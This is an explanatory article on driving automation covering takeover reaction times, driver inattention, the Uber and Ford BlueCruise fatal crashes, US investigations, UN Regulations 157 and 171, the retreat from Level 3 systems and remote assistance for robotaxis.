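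A continuous version of this process would collect takeovers, retrain the planner, send the update to the cars, and collect the new version's mistakes. Ren and colleagues cite *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles*, a 2026 paper in Nature Communications, in support of learning from a deployed planner's own experience. But according to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers still mostly use such feedback as a fixed dataset for a single round of training. Ren and colleagues also used a fixed dataset and a single round in their own experiment.

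### Better software produces fewer takeovers

To collect 11,162 takeovers, a fleet must drive about 112,000 kilometres if one happens every 10 kilometres, and about 112 million if one happens every 10,000. A hundred thousand customers' cars that each drive 30 kilometres a day with the software on would cover the longer distance in about five weeks, while a hundred test cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would need about 15 years. Shi and colleagues found that even in a simulator, people had to intervene only at junctions and turns, because the software handled most straight roads well.

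As the software improves, a smaller share of the remaining takeovers also reveal its mistakes. Suppose drivers take over for their own convenience once every 100 kilometres, however good the software is. If the software also makes a mistake that needs a takeover every 100 kilometres, half of all takeovers reveal a mistake. If it improves to one such mistake every 10,000 kilometres, only about 1% of takeovers do. A filter that wrongly kept 3% of the convenience takeovers would then keep about three of them for every real mistake. A method like Ren and colleagues', which starts by marking down whatever the software did before a takeover, would therefore need better filtering as the software improved.

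### Why takeover counts are a poor measure of driving

California has required companies that test automated cars with safety drivers to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are times when the car leaves automated mode because the technology fails or safety requires it. Journalists and companies have often used these figures to rank developers. But companies can differ in how they judge whether safety required a takeover, and a cautious safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one with the same software.

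The kind of road matters at least as much. Suppose company A's software needs a takeover every 10,000 kilometres on motorways and every 100 in cities, and company B's needs them half as often, every 20,000 and 200 kilometres. If A does 90% of its driving on motorways and B does 90% in cities, A has 1.1 takeovers per 1,000 kilometres and B has 4.5, about four times as many, even though B's software is better on both kinds of road.

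A simple count of takeovers also gives a missed exit the same weight as a near-collision with a child. Mistakes that the safety driver fails to notice aren't counted, so an inattentive driver can make the software look better. A company could improve its figures by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its tests more dangerous.

Small counts give only a rough estimate of the disengagement rate, even when everyone counts disengagements in the same way. World Engine's road test covered about 200 kilometres without a disengagement. By the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, this shows with 95% confidence only that the system disengages less than once every 67 kilometres on average. Zhou and colleagues cite a US average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement, from a 2021 paper. To show with the same confidence that it matched that average,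 the car would have to drive about 141,000 kilometres without a disengagement.

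## What happens when a driver has to take over

Takeover logs contain only the cases in which the driver acted. Some drivers act too late or not at all, and whether a person can serve as the last safeguard depends on how often that happens. It also depends on whether the car requests a takeover, as a Level 3 car must, or fails without warning, as a Level 2 car may.

### From the warning to steady driving

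Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads. It comes to roadworks it cannot handle and issues a takeover request. The driver has to notice the request, look up, understand the traffic, decide what to do, act, and then return the car to steady driving. These steps overlap, since people often reach for the wheel before they know why they have to take over.

Drivers put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites two experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations.

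People can also recognise an obvious danger quickly if they expect one. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people short clips of road footage, half of which contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about 0.25 seconds to give the right answer 80% of the time, and older viewers needed about 0.45 seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board cites this experiment in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), its final report on two crashes in 2024.

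Understanding the rest of the traffic takes much longer. In 2017 Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their placements stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who changes lanes two seconds after looking up may therefore know there is a car behind, but not how fast it is approaching.

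Horrey and Wickens (2007) used a simulator to measure how long people took to decide and act when they were driving manually and glancing at a display inside the car. Occasionally a hazard appeared as they looked up, about 2.5 seconds before they would hit it. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

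Steady driving is the last thing to return after a takeover. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering.

Most studies report a single figure, the takeover time. Liang and colleagues define it as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. This leaves out the time needed to stabilise the car, and the driver may not yet understand the situation when making that first input. Feng (2026) likewise argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that the first control input is an incomplete measure of readiness, because a driver's visual attention, understanding and ability to control the car develop at different rates.

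### Why an average takeover time misleads

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues use as a main source, covered 520 sets of takeovers. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual sets ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' test drivers were already supposed to be watching the road, whereas many participants in simulators were reading or watching a video. This is a more likely reason for the gap than the difference between real cars and simulators, to which Liang and colleagues attribute it.

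Heavy traffic also slows takeovers. Körber and colleagues (2016) found that younger drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Drivers also tend to take longer when they have more time available. Wu and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 2.1 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds before the car reached its limit, and 3.5 seconds when they had 11. A short takeover time can therefore mean that drivers felt rushed, and rushed takeovers tend to be worse. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put no time pressure on drivers in a simulator, the slowest took more than 25 seconds.

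An average also doesn't show how long slow drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Takeover times are skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly and a minority taking far longer. In an experiment Li and colleagues published in 2018, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

Suppose such a driver is in a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour, or 33.3 metres per second, and the takeover request comes 7 seconds before the car would hit a stationary lorry. Many experiments use this time budget, which here amounts to 233 metres. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 69 metres to stop. The driver therefore has to start braking within

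(233 − 69) / 33.3 = 4.9 seconds

A driver with the average takeover time travels 144 metres before braking and stops about 20 metres short of the lorry. But if the times follow a lognormal curve, a common skewed shape, about 30% of drivers would brake too late to stop in time, and about 8% would hit the lorry before reacting at all. The drivers in the experiment faced no urgent danger, so drivers might react faster with a lorry ahead, and some could steer around it. Still, a car that gives the average driver enough time to stop can leave a large minority without enough.

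Researchers who have tested particular time budgets recommend 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated that these recommendations leave an average of 6 seconds after the driver's first input, more than twice the takeover time. But drivers may ignore a very early request because they take it for a false alarm.

### When the car gives no warning

In a silent failure, like the motorcycle conflict that George and colleagues staged, the driver gets no request to take over. The available time starts when the danger becomes visible, and the driver loses any part of it spent looking elsewhere. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 167 metres during a five-second look at a screen.

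Looking at the road may not be enough either, because people are bad at spotting things they do not expect. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) also showed people brief clips of road footage, only 1% of which contained a hazard. The viewers missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. Drivers will therefore perform better in an experiment where a failure occurs every ten minutes than on a road where one occurs once a year.

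Drivers of Level 2 cars may not know which failures to expect. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. In the 2022 cars that the NTSB investigated, the cruise control would not slow down for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 miles per hour unless the sensors had detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual gave general warnings about the cruise control but did not mention this limit.

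Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could still react at those speeds, but only when the combined camera and radar data gave it the highest level of confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that level for a stationary car at night and at motorway speed. Only the driver could therefore be relied on to avoid hitting a broken-down car in the dark.

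### Why drivers stop watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. The person then has to monitor a machine that nearly always works and step in when something happens that its designers did not foresee. These are the hardest cases, and the person has had less practice than someone who does the whole job by hand.

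Bainbridge drew on research into vigilance, which began with radar operators in the Second World War. Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

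Studies of drivers on real roads show a similar decline. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. By the end of the month, drivers of a Volvo with Level 2 steering assistance were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The exact ratio is uncertain with so few volunteers, but Bainbridge's argument predicts the trend, since people learn from a month of uneventful driving that they seldom need to watch.

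Morando and colleagues (2021) studied where Tesla drivers looked before and after switching off Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on 290 occasions in ordinary motorway driving. The drivers looked at the road less, and at things unrelated to driving more, before switching it off than afterwards. They did not make up for this with longer looks ahead. These takeovers were routine and not dangerous, so the drivers may have been right to judge that they could safely look away. But when the system fails without warning, the drive seems routine until it is almost too late to respond.

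Better driving software helps in training only if the human supervisor stays alert, and on the road it can make the car and driver together less safe if the driver pays less attention. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of them. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. A new version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has relaxed and misses 20%, so one goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. If the driver missed only 5%, the new version would be safer, with one uncorrected mistake every 200,000 miles. Judging whether a new version is safer requires measuring both how often the software makes dangerous mistakes and how often the driver misses them.

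### A paid safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated test car. A company can train its safety drivers, supervise them and limit their hours, but those measures were not enough to prevent this crash.

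According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross into the car's path. Uber's designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

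The system detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to prevent the car from braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. But the system alerted her only after the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, to keep the two from interfering.

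The safety driver had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer only as the car reached Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

An earlier warning might have saved Herzberg. At 44 miles per hour, the car travelled about 110 metres in the 5.6 seconds between first detecting her and hitting her, and it needed only about 24 metres to brake to a stop. A driver alerted at the first detection would have had more than four seconds to start braking, which is longer than the average takeover time in most studies. But the system had not yet predicted that Herzberg would cross, and a driver who heard an alarm for every unidentified object beside the road would soon have learned to ignore alarms.

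The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to supervise its drivers or prevent them from becoming complacent. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, and managers rarely checked the video recordings of drivers. Herzberg's impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

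### Two customers with their hands off the wheel

Six years later, two customers crashed into stationary cars they had failed to notice while Ford's BlueCruise was driving. Both were in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E at night, on motorways where Ford allowed hands-free driving.

On 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford from San Antonio, Texas, to Houston and following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. The road was straight and lit, so the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of 75 miles per hour. An attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

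The Ford's camera tracked the driver's eyes, and the car alerted him after he had looked away from the road for five seconds. It had done so 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he kept looking at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. One part of the NTSB's report says he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total during that period, and another says about one second. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Each glance at the road, however short, restarted the five-second timer, so the car recorded him as attentive and did not alert him again.

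The Ford's driver showed no signs of intoxication and knew the car well after driving it for nearly 12,000 miles. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped there. The woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, saw the Honda late but changed lanes in time. She did not remember seeing any lights on it, but investigators concluded that at least some were probably on.

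Eight days later, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford with BlueCruise engaged at about 72 miles per hour through a work zone with a limit of 45. A Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The other two drivers died. They had been outside their cars or getting out.

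In the five seconds before impact, the camera recorded the Ford driver's eyes as on the road. But a photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone just above the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using it, although phone records show no call or text at the time. It estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found traces of cannabis. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 the case still had no trial date, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

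The car's sensors did little better than its driver. They first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the crash, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

The Ford's speed left its driver much less time to react. The bend allowed a view of at least 160 metres, which a car covers in about 5 seconds at 71 miles per hour and 7.9 seconds at 45. Another driver ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped cars and then crashed into the barriers. Her car may have hidden the Elantra until the last few seconds, but the Ford recorded too little data for the investigators to tell. They judged that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time at least to begin avoiding the Elantra. It is less clear whether a sober, attentive driver could have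 done so at 72 miles per hour.

The NTSB attributed both crashes to the Ford drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to their overreliance on the automation. For the Philadelphia crash, it also cited impairment as a cause and excessive speed as a contributing factor. It criticised Ford for allowing BlueCruise to drive so far above the speed limit in roadworks. In San Antonio, the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash.

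### Open federal inquiries

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, can order a recall if it finds a defect. An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if the evidence suggests a significant problem. NHTSA moved its BlueCruise investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

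NHTSA's inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, has also reached that stage. NHTSA opened it in 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that by spring 2026 the inquiry covered nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA found that the system had not recognised the poor visibility and had not alerted drivers until just before impact. In several cases, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

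Tesla says that a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes. NHTSA replies that failures occurred both before and after updates. Tesla has also acknowledged that it may have missed some crashes because of gaps in its data. Sharing responsibility is hard in poor visibility, because the glare or fog that obscures the cameras' view can also prevent an attentive driver from seeing the danger in time. If the alert comes late, the driver has only a small fraction of the time that even an average takeover takes.

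In September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of devices from Comma, a company whose openpilot software adds automated steering and speed control to existing cars. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* reports five crashes with stopped or slow-moving vehicles that injured 14 people, three of them fatally. More than 30,000 Americans reportedly use the system. NHTSA suspects that the system did not adequately detect or respond to other vehicles, but the agency knows only that the device was powered on or engaged in all five crashes, so the software may not have been driving every time.

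### Whether partial automation makes driving safer

Ford and the NTSB draw different lessons from the two BlueCruise crashes. Skores reported for CNN, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, that Ford pointed out the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures. In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, a Ford spokesperson also called alcohol impairment a key factor. This is a strong point about the Philadelphia crash, since a drunk driver with a phone might well have crashed without BlueCruise. It applies less to the San Antonio crash, where the impaired driver was the one whose car the Ford hit.

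The crashes involved known limits of the design, so the absence of defects does not show that the system is safe. The cruise control was designed to ignore stationary cars at that speed, and the eye-tracking system was designed to accept a brief glance at the road. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy responded to the findings by calling for stronger safety standards and better oversight. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that people who can take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off the driving too.

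The best argument for partial automation is that an attentive driver and a computer can catch each other's mistakes. The software keeps the car in its lane when the driver sneezes, and the driver brakes for a stopped car that the software has missed. If each missed one danger in 100 and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss one in 10,000. But the argument holds only if the driver watches as carefully as they would without automation and the two fail in different situations. Darkness, glare and sudden obstacles are difficult for both.

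There is good evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes by itself. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS found in 2017 that cars with both collision warnings and automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as similar cars without them. These systems act only when a collision is near, so they give drivers little reason to stop watching the road.

The results for partial automation are less encouraging. In a 2024 study that the NTSB cites, Cicchino compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After accounting for differences such as headlight quality, she found no reduction in crash rates from the Level 2 systems. The IIHS concluded that the systems are mainly convenience features, and the NTSB takes a similar view.

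That study does not rule out a benefit for careful users, because it covered everyone who had the system, including people who seldom switched it on or who used their phones while it drove. The cars were also from model years 2013 to 2019, and hands-free systems may do better because they steer more smoothly, or worse because they require less of the driver. Still, carmakers sell to the general public, so if a system is safe only for fully attentive drivers but makes people less attentive, it should be judged by its effect on actual drivers.

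Crash counts for newer systems are not yet enough to answer the question. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. The list is probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called.

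A fatal crash rate depends on the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. Three fatal crashes in 500 million miles would be a rate of 0.6 per 100 million, while three in 100 million miles would be a rate of 3. As with disengagements, the kind of road also matters, since drivers use hands-free systems on motorways, where fatal crashes are rarer. A fair test would compare similar drivers on the same motorways, in similar weather and at similar times of day, with the system on and off. It would also count crashes that happen just after a driver takes over, since the automation may have caused them.

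## Ways to keep a takeover possible, or to do without it

A carmaker that can't count on drivers to keep watching the road can monitor them, allow more time for a takeover, or build a car that stops by itself. A robotaxi company can also have people help its cars remotely.

### Checking whether the driver is watching

Cars on sale use one or more of these sensors to judge whether the driver is paying attention.

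| Sensor | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor in the steering | Whether something is turning the wheel | A driver who nudges the wheel while reading |
| Camera that tracks the head | Which way the face points | Eyes lowered to a phone while the head stays up |
| Camera that tracks the eyes | Where the eyes point and whether they are open | Daydreaming, drunkenness, or a phone held in line with the road |

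Torque sensors are cheap because electric power steering already needs one, but they are easy to fool. In 2021, the US magazine Consumer Reports hung a weighted chain on a Tesla's steering wheel, and the car drove around a test track with nobody in the driver's seat. They also bother attentive drivers. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 volunteers drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles, about one every three miles. For about half of the reminders, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register.

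The volunteers quickly learned to respond to the reminders. Only 72 of the reminders were followed by a stronger warning, and the rate of stronger warnings fell by 64% after the first week. So warnings change what drivers do, but these drivers may only have learned to nudge the wheel in time.

An eye-tracking camera measures something closer to attention, but how well it detects distraction depends heavily on how the software counts glances. In the San Antonio crash, each brief look at the road restarted Ford's five-second timer. Suppose a driver alternates between looking at a screen for 1.4 seconds and at the road for 0.2 seconds. A timer that restarts with each look at the road would never go off, even though the driver looks away 87% of the time. For repeated glances, the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP uses a limit of 10 seconds of looking away in any 30, which this driver would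 reach after about 11 seconds.

A camera cannot show whether a driver who looks at the road has understood the traffic. Feng gives the example of a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation or may just be doing as the car asked. Further questions could help determine which, but they take time and attention that the driver needs for the takeover.

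Drivers have more reason to respond to a warning if ignoring it has a consequence. BMW's newest Level 2 system can set off by itself when a traffic light turns green, but BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) notes that the car stays put if its camera detects that the driver is inattentive. A stronger penalty is a lockout, which stops a driver from using the system for a while. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to add more prominent warnings and to suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

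Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had gone far enough, citing 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Those crashes show that the changes did not solve the problem, but determining whether the lockouts helped would require comparing crash rates per mile before and after the update.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

A Level 3 driver may look away, so monitoring only has to establish that they could take over if asked. The European Union, Japan and many other countries, though not the United States, apply UN Regulation 157 to Level 3 lane-keeping systems. The version in force since January 2023, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and that physically separate the two directions of traffic. It also sets out what the car must do after issuing a takeover request,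 or "transition demand" in the regulation's terms.

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Show a visual warning, add a sound or a warning the driver can feel, and switch off films and other entertainment on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Strengthen the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring the car to a stop, with the hazard lights on |

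The car keeps driving throughout. If it holds a speed of v metres per second for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre, it travels

distance = 10v + v²/(2 × 4)

At 130 kilometres per hour, or 36.1 metres per second, the car travels 361 + 163 = 524 metres and stops 19 seconds after the request. At 60 kilometres per hour it needs about 200 metres. If the point where the car will reach its limit is known in advance, for example a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before that point. It may also slow down while it waits, which shortens the distance.

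If something unexpected happens, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, but it can't rely on the driver to avoid the obstacle. In many takeover experiments, a driver who responds too late hits a stationary vehicle. A car that meets Regulation 157 must be able to stop behind such a vehicle by itself from any speed at which the system operates, and must brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent.

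Ten seconds is enough for most people to respond. Based on the lognormal curve fitted to the reaction times of older drivers who had been reading, only about 1% would not have reacted by then. But a quick response can be dangerous, because drivers need longer to understand the surrounding traffic than to reach for the wheel. Under the regulation, the system may switch off after a request once the driver is holding the wheel and appears attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead counts as attentive, so a driver can get full control after two seconds without knowing what is behind the car.

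The regulation offers some protection against clumsy takeovers. The car may reduce or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, and it may fade out its steering support after the system switches off.

The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It has to request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Otherwise, it needs at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the car could, within the regulation, take 30 seconds to judge the driver unavailable, warn for another 15 before requesting a takeover, and wait at least 10 more before it begins to stop. It would drive for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at top speed, with the driver asleep. This is acceptable only if the automation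 can drive safely for that long without help.

The regulation is weakest when the car breaks down. After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the car may begin to stop at once, and the regulation allows for it no longer meeting the other requirements. The driver may then have to take over without the ten seconds. A supplement adopted in 2025 deals with terminology and lane changes, and the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) mentions no change to these timings.

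### Regulation 171 and the gap in US rules

UN Regulation 171 (2024) covers Level 2 systems. Its original text requires carmakers to keep the driver engaged and to discourage overreliance. It does not require the car to keep driving for a ten-second period. When the system detects that it has exceeded its limits, it goes into stand-by, notifies the driver immediately and withdraws its assistance in a way the driver can control. If it predicts that it will reach a limit, it must give the driver suitable notice.

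The carmaker must list any limits that the system cannot detect and convince the approval authority that they don't make the system unsafe. A carmaker would have to explain a limit like that of Ford's cruise control, which would not slow down for some stationary cars at motorway speeds. The authority might accept the explanation, and drivers might still not know about the limit. The regulation also requires the system to lower its maximum speed when it detects a lower speed limit, although the carmaker may let the driver reject the change. This partly addresses the NTSB's criticism of BlueCruise's speed in roadworks.

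Later versions of Regulation 171 give the system more freedom. The first set of amendments allowed it to start manoeuvres by itself and to skip some requests to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). These amendments came into force on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas*, Spanish edition, 2025). UN delegates adopted a second set in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

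According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), this second set lets a car decide to overtake without the driver's confirmation. The driver's hands may be off the wheel on motorways but must be on it elsewhere. The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead. ETSC, which campaigns for road safety, objects that drivers remain fully responsible for a task that people do badly. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring rules but worried that the changes could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

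The United States has no comparable approval rules. In an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, NTSB vice chair Michael Graham says there are no clear federal standards for these systems, so they vary greatly from one carmaker to another. The IIHS has tried to apply some pressure by publishing ratings. In 2024 it rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including driver monitoring, warnings and emergency procedures, and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

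The United States does better at collecting evidence after cars go on sale. Carmakers there must report certain crashes to NHTSA, whereas ETSC complains that the EU has no central agency to monitor such crashes. So although Europe's approval rules are more demanding than America's, its regulators may find it harder to learn how well those rules work.

### Stopping when nobody responds

If the driver never responds, both UN regulations require the car to stop. Under Regulation 157, it should stop in the safest place it can reach. The shoulder is usually best, but the car may stop in its own lane if it can't change lanes. A system that operates above 60 kilometres per hour must be able to change lanes while stopping. Under Regulation 171, a Level 2 car must come to a safe stop if the driver remains unavailable after a series of warnings. If it can suggest or start lane changes, it must also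 be able to make them while stopping on a highway.

In a traffic jam, stopping in lane is fairly safe because the cars behind are already moving slowly. On an open motorway at night, a stopped car is as much of a hazard as the Honda in San Antonio. Hazard lights help an attentive driver, but a driver who relies on a Level 2 system may not notice them in time. Pulling onto the shoulder takes the car out of traffic, but it has to cross other lanes first, perhaps with a failed sensor, and there may be no shoulder nearby.

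The car also has to recognise when it should stay where it is. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor crash. Pulling over would have been reasonable after many crashes, but this time the car dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, for about 20 feet.

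### Why carmakers are withdrawing Level 3

A car that must stop safely after a failure needs backups for the systems it uses to stop. *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* (Auto.cz) reports that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot has backup steering, brakes and power supply, and backups for some sensors. Regulation 157 allows Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, but BMW's system worked only up to 60 km/h on approved stretches of German motorway, and not in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C.

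In Germany this option cost €5,110, while BMW charges €1,450 in the iX3 for a hands-free Level 2 system that works at up to 130 kilometres per hour. Buyers had to pay about 3.5 times as much to be able to look away in slow traffic, and too few bought the option for BMW to make a profit, according to BMWBLOG. The German magazine auto motor und sport, in *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*, adds that BMW's liability while the system was driving made testing and documentation much more demanding.

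BMW offered Level 3 from 2024 to mid-2026. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company has kept developing the technology. Its development chief, Joachim Post, points to rapid progress in China. In December 2025, Chinese regulators approved two Level 3 models, one from Changan and one from Arcfox, for limited use on set roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

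Mercedes-Benz has also paused Drive Pilot. In the United States, the system worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. Drivers paid for the hardware, plus $2,500 a year. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also mentions trouble with the lidar supplier, Luminar, which later went bankrupt. A Mercedes spokesperson said that a system that benefits customers much more would follow in two or three years.

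Stellantis stopped its own Level 3 programme in August 2025 over cost, technical difficulties and doubts about demand, according to *Автопилотът масово отпада от новите коли* in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА, which also cites a McKinsey estimate that developing a Level 3 system costs about $1.5 billion. None of these companies has said that drivers failed to respond to takeover requests, and their reasons were mostly commercial, so the withdrawals are not evidence that Level 3 takeovers are unsafe in practice.

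### Help from a distance

A driverless robotaxi has nobody on board to take over, but it may send a request for help to someone in a control room. In remote assistance, that person gives advice and the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data connection.

Waymo described its version of remote assistance, called fleet response, in a 2024 blog post. A car that comes to an unusual arrangement of traffic cones can send a human agent images and a question about which lane is closed. The agent can answer the question, suggest a lane or propose a path. The car's software then decides whether to follow the advice, and Waymo says the software stays in control throughout. Tesla told US senator Ed Markey in 2026 that its remote staff can also drive a car directly, as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour.

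Delay explains why a company would set such a low limit. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to return. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 21 metres in that time, and a car at 10 miles per hour covers about 7. If the connection fails, a remotely driven car has to stop or drive itself, in a situation its software may already have failed to handle. A car that is only waiting for advice can stay where it is, so the delay makes it wait longer but seldom causes a crash.

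Bad advice can still make the car do something dangerous. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and queried a remote agent about whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the agent wrongly answered no, and the software, relying on that answer, drove the car past the bus.

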